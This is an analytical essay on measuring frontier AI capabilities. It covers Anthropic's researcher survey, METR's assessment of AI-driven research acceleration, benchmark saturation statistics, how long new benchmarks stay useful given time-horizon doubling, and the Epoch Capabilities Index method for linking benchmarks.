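Asking experts is much quicker. When Opus 4.6 reached the top of Anthropic's tests, the company asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher working remotely. They said no. A yes would have pointed to ASL-4, where Anthropic's policy requires stronger safeguards. The survey let Anthropic ask directly about the ability that worried it, and the researchers knew the job. But they worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and Chan accepts that outsiders may distrust their answer. Their answer would also be hard to compare with a survey at another company, where junior researchers may do different work. Independent forecasters don't have this conflict of interest, but they may know less about the models, and Cotra's first forecast shows how quickly even an informed forecast can look wrong.

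Chan's remaining suggestion is to give independent assessors access to a company's internal information. When he wrote, such efforts were just beginning. METR has since carried out a large one at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent over eleven weeks there, until 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though figures near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

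According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose where they depended on redacted material. But Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the redactions include METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause of the continuing acceleration, so readers have to take that conclusion on trust.

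We have some reason to trust METR, because it published a disagreement with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

An assessment like this is also slow. Once METR has its tasks, it can usually measure a new model's time horizon in a week or two and compare it with those of earlier models. The work at Anthropic took more than five times as long and covered one company. Meanwhile, METR also had to evaluate a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, before its release. For that evaluation, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including an interview, a questionnaire and scores on 212 benchmarks. The main published measurement in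 the longer assessment, an index of model capabilities, is also built from benchmark scores. So far, outside assessors have used more context to interpret benchmark results, and they still need benchmarks on which different models get different scores.

Chan's last objection applies to all of these methods. They can provide an upper bound only while models are below the dangerous level, and if models keep improving, an accurate measurement will eventually show that they aren't. Anthropic may be close to that point with automated research. In a filing for its stock market listing in early November 2026, it said that it "may imminently meet" its policy's threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, and Cotra concludes from METR's report that the company already has. Chan doesn't know what companies should do once AI develops faster than anyone can easily measure it. He mentions giving up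 or taking more drastic steps, but says only that people should stop treating the question as hypothetical.

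## Whether better design makes a benchmark last, and whether a short-lived one is worth building

Chan and Burnham both expect new benchmarks to saturate, but they disagree about how valuable another one would be. Its value depends partly on whether good design can make it last longer.

### What 60 benchmarks show about design

Akhtar and colleagues tested several common beliefs about what makes a benchmark last. They took 60 text-only benchmarks from AI companies' reports and the research literature, and recorded each one's age, size, answer format and method of construction. They then calculated a saturation index, S, from the scores of the five best models:

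S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ is the best score, s₅ is the fifth best, and SE is the standard error of the gap between them, or roughly how big a gap chance alone would produce. If the top five models are bunched together within the noise, S is close to 1. As they spread out, it falls towards 0. The standard error is

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

where n is the number of items. The usual formula divides by n itself. The study uses the square root because a few benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of items and would otherwise dominate the results.

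Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth best 92% on two tests, one with 400 items and one with 10,000. On the smaller test, the effective size is √400 = 20 and the standard error is 7.8 percentage points, so the three-point gap gives R = 0.39 and S = 0.86. On the larger test, the effective size is 100, the standard error is 3.5 points, and S is 0.48. The study counts an S of 0.7 or more as high saturation, so the smaller test is highly saturated and the larger one only moderately so.

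By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. Benchmarks with private test sets were no less saturated than public ones, and those with open-ended answers were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones. Larger benchmarks and those assembled by experts were less saturated. These results give weaker support than they appear to for each of three recommendations to builders: hiring experts, writing many questions and not relying on a private test set.

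Only four of the benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed even a large benefit from privacy. If keeping a test private cut its chance of being saturated from 50% to 25%, two or more of the four would still be saturated about a quarter of the time. Even if privacy doesn't slow saturation, it helps prevent contamination.

The result for test size is partly built into the index, because the formula includes n. Extra items help rank models by making small differences easier to detect, but they don't help with an upper bound, because a model that scores 95% on 10,000 items has still solved nearly all of them.

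The count of 29 also depends on how the index treats size, so it is less reliable than the benchmarks' order from most to least saturated. When the researchers used n instead of its square root, that order hardly changed, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category.

Some of the 29 may be stagnant rather than saturated, because the index doesn't measure how close scores are to the ceiling. LiveBench has an index of 0.99 even though its top models score only about 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues describe as stagnation. They recommend regular updates to make benchmarks last, but LiveBench, whose makers regularly update its questions to limit contamination, shows that updates alone don't keep the top models' scores distinguishable.

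The finding that expert-built benchmarks saturate less is hard to separate from the effect of age, because the crowdsourced benchmarks in the sample were older and models had had more time to master them. Akhtar and colleagues report that expert-built benchmarks were also less saturated at comparable ages, and they name two that had held up well. But MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems they also class as expert-built, has a saturation index of 0.92, and applying their formula to the GPQA scores they list gives about 0.8.

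Even the effect of age is uncertain. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant, though age and test size were the most consistent predictors when the researchers analysed all the factors together. The study recorded which benchmarks were saturated at one time, not how long each took to get there. It therefore gives builders good reasons to care about design, but no basis for estimating how many months a better design would add.

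### How much life is left after a six-month build

A more direct way to make a benchmark last is to set tasks far beyond what models can do now. Time horizons can be used to estimate roughly how much longer it would last. In November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

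Suppose a team starts work today on a benchmark whose longest tasks would take a skilled person 216 hours, or more than five working weeks. Since 216 is eight times 27, models need three doublings to reach those tasks, which takes about 11 months at 3.6 months per doubling. If the benchmark takes six months to build, it has about five months of use left when it comes out. With a doubling time of seven months, the earlier long-run rate, it would have 15 months.

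In general, the months of use left are

d × log₂(T/h) − L

where d is the doubling time in months, T is the length of the longest tasks, h is the time horizon when building starts and L is the lead time in months. The table shows how the result changes with lead time in the same example.

| Lead time | Use left if horizons double every 3.6 months | Use left if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
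| 3 months | about 8 months | 18 months |
| 6 months | about 5 months | 15 months |
| 12 months | none | 9 months |

At the faster rate, a benchmark that took a year to build would be out of date about a month before release. Doubling the length of the longest tasks, to 432 hours, would add only 3.6 months to its useful life and would make human baselines far more expensive. The team would gain about as much by cutting the build from six months to two and a half. This supports Burnham's advice to build in small steps, at least while progress is this fast.

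These figures assume the benchmark is useful until the horizon reaches its longest tasks, which is generous. Putting an upper bound on a model's horizon requires tasks well beyond it. If evaluators want the longest tasks to be at least twice the horizon, the benchmark's useful life is one doubling time shorter, and the five months shrink to about one. The benchmark could still rank models after that.

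Mistakes in timing the tasks also matter, although an error that affects the old and new tasks equally cancels out because the calculation uses only the ratio between them. If a team guesses the length of its new tasks and overestimates it by a factor of 2.3, the size of error that ErnestScribbler considered, it will overestimate the benchmark's life by more than four months. Most of the five months would then be lost.

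The calculation also assumes that each doubling is about equally hard for AI. Fithian found this to be roughly true for METR's tasks outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes. But he used METR's older set of 228 tasks, and nobody knows whether the pattern holds for tasks that take weeks.

### Whether AI can shorten the build

If AI progress shortens the life of benchmarks, it might also shorten the time needed to build them. Adamczewski guesses that AI doubles his speed. If that applied to the whole project, a six-month build would take three months, and the useful life of the benchmark in the example above would rise from about five months to eight.

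It probably doesn't apply to the whole project. One task in METR's November evaluations asked models to design new AI evaluations, which METR researchers scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is a bad sign for benchmarks with open-ended answers because they need a human or automated grader.

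This fits what benchmark builders told Epoch AI in May. Burnham said that some projects are held up by a lack of "taste in tasks", a sense of which problems are worth including. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote all the code for a benchmark of chess puzzles, but Burnham had to look at the puzzles and work out what was wrong with them. Adamczewski found that models also had poor taste in programs for MirrorCode. They were still useful because they could keep suggesting programs for him to choose from, and the newer models' suggestions met more of his criteria.

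Suppose half of a six-month build is coding and the other half is choosing and checking tasks. If AI doubles the speed of only the coding, the build takes four and a half months, and the benchmark gains a month and a half of use. Even if the coding took no time, the build would still take three months. Hiring more people has a similar limit. Many mathematicians can write problems for FrontierMath: Open Problems at the same time, but Burnham reviews every one himself.

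Burnham guessed that AI would be able to build a whole benchmark on request in six months to three years, and he leaned towards the longer end. METR's result six months later is consistent with a longer wait. AI could improve quickly at building benchmarks too, but a team starting now should plan to have people choose the tasks.

### Joining short-lived benchmarks into one scale

A benchmark can be useful for tracking progress even if it lasts only a few months, as long as its results can be connected to those of other benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this by giving each model a single score based on its results across many tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which uses the formula

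score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer looks for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once.

An example with three models and two benchmarks, both with α equal to 1, shows how the joining works. On the old benchmark, model A scores 50% and model B scores 88%, which puts B two units above A. On the new one, B scores 12% and model C scores 50%, which puts C two units above B. C is therefore four units above A, even though A and C were never run on the same benchmark.

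The link depends entirely on B. A score of 100% on the old benchmark or zero on the new one would not have shown how far B's ability was above or below that benchmark's range. Linking two benchmarks therefore requires some models that have been tested on both and scored above zero and below 100% on each. A new benchmark is too hard for this if the models that have saturated the previous one still score zero on it, and the scale then needs a third benchmark of intermediate difficulty.

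Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores cover only about a fifth of the possible pairings, but that was enough to connect the models and benchmarks. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because those models provide too little overlap. They think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had scored well on them and so there was little evidence of how difficult they were.

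The scale predicted METR's time horizons fairly well, and better than GPQA scores alone did. But a single number can't describe a model that is unusually good or bad at one kind of work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than the scale predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images. A model could therefore become much better at hacking, for example, with little change in its overall score.

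A more basic problem is that the scale's units may not be equal. The formula treats going from 50% to 62% on a benchmark as about the same increase in capability as going from 90% to 94%, but only because of the shape of the curve the researchers chose. A different S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and put the models in nearly the same order, but with different distances between them. The scale is therefore good evidence that one model is better than another, but much weaker evidence that one improvement was twice as large as another or that progress has sped up.

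Changing the benchmarks can also change the apparent speed of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration in several measures around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. Many newer benchmarks test mathematics, programming and long chains of reasoning, the tasks those models do best, so some of the acceleration could come from the shift in what people were testing. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

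Time horizons have the same problem. An hour is always the same length, but going from one hour to two may not be the same improvement in ability as going from 10 hours to 20. No current measure of general AI ability has units known to be equal.

A series of short-lived benchmarks can largely replace one that lasts for tracking progress. It can't set an upper bound on capability, because combining saturated benchmarks doesn't produce a task that the best model fails. Evaluators who need an upper bound must therefore always have at least one test that is still too hard.

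### What evaluation groups ask for

METR faced this need in June, when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5 before its release (METR, 2026). It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound but could not find one. METR said it would have to develop more tasks that were both hard and "production-ready" to get a bound from testing alone. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based that judgement on other evidence, including past trends, information from Anthropic and mistakes the model made on an open-ended research task.

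This fits METR's broader plans. In late 2025, METR said it wanted tools that could measure dangerous capabilities as they advanced, and a better understanding of how benchmark scores relate to what models can do in the real world.

Epoch AI instead wants more benchmarks that cover a wide enough range of models, particularly outside programming and mathematics. It says a shortage of these was the main limit on its study of acceleration. Such a benchmark needs easy items as well as hard ones, so that old and new models both get informative scores. METR's 38 tasks were all chosen for difficulty, which suits an upper bound but would reveal little about older models.

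There is also money for making better use of existing benchmarks. Google DeepMind paid for the work by Ho and colleagues, and two of its researchers co-wrote it. The method costs very little to run because it reuses published scores, and it doesn't require any one benchmark to last.

These groups mostly say they need difficulty, range and relevance to real work. Durability matters to them because a durable test stays hard enough or wide enough to use. A benchmark that would last only a few more months would have met METR's needs in June, provided it was ready and Mythos 5 could not solve it.
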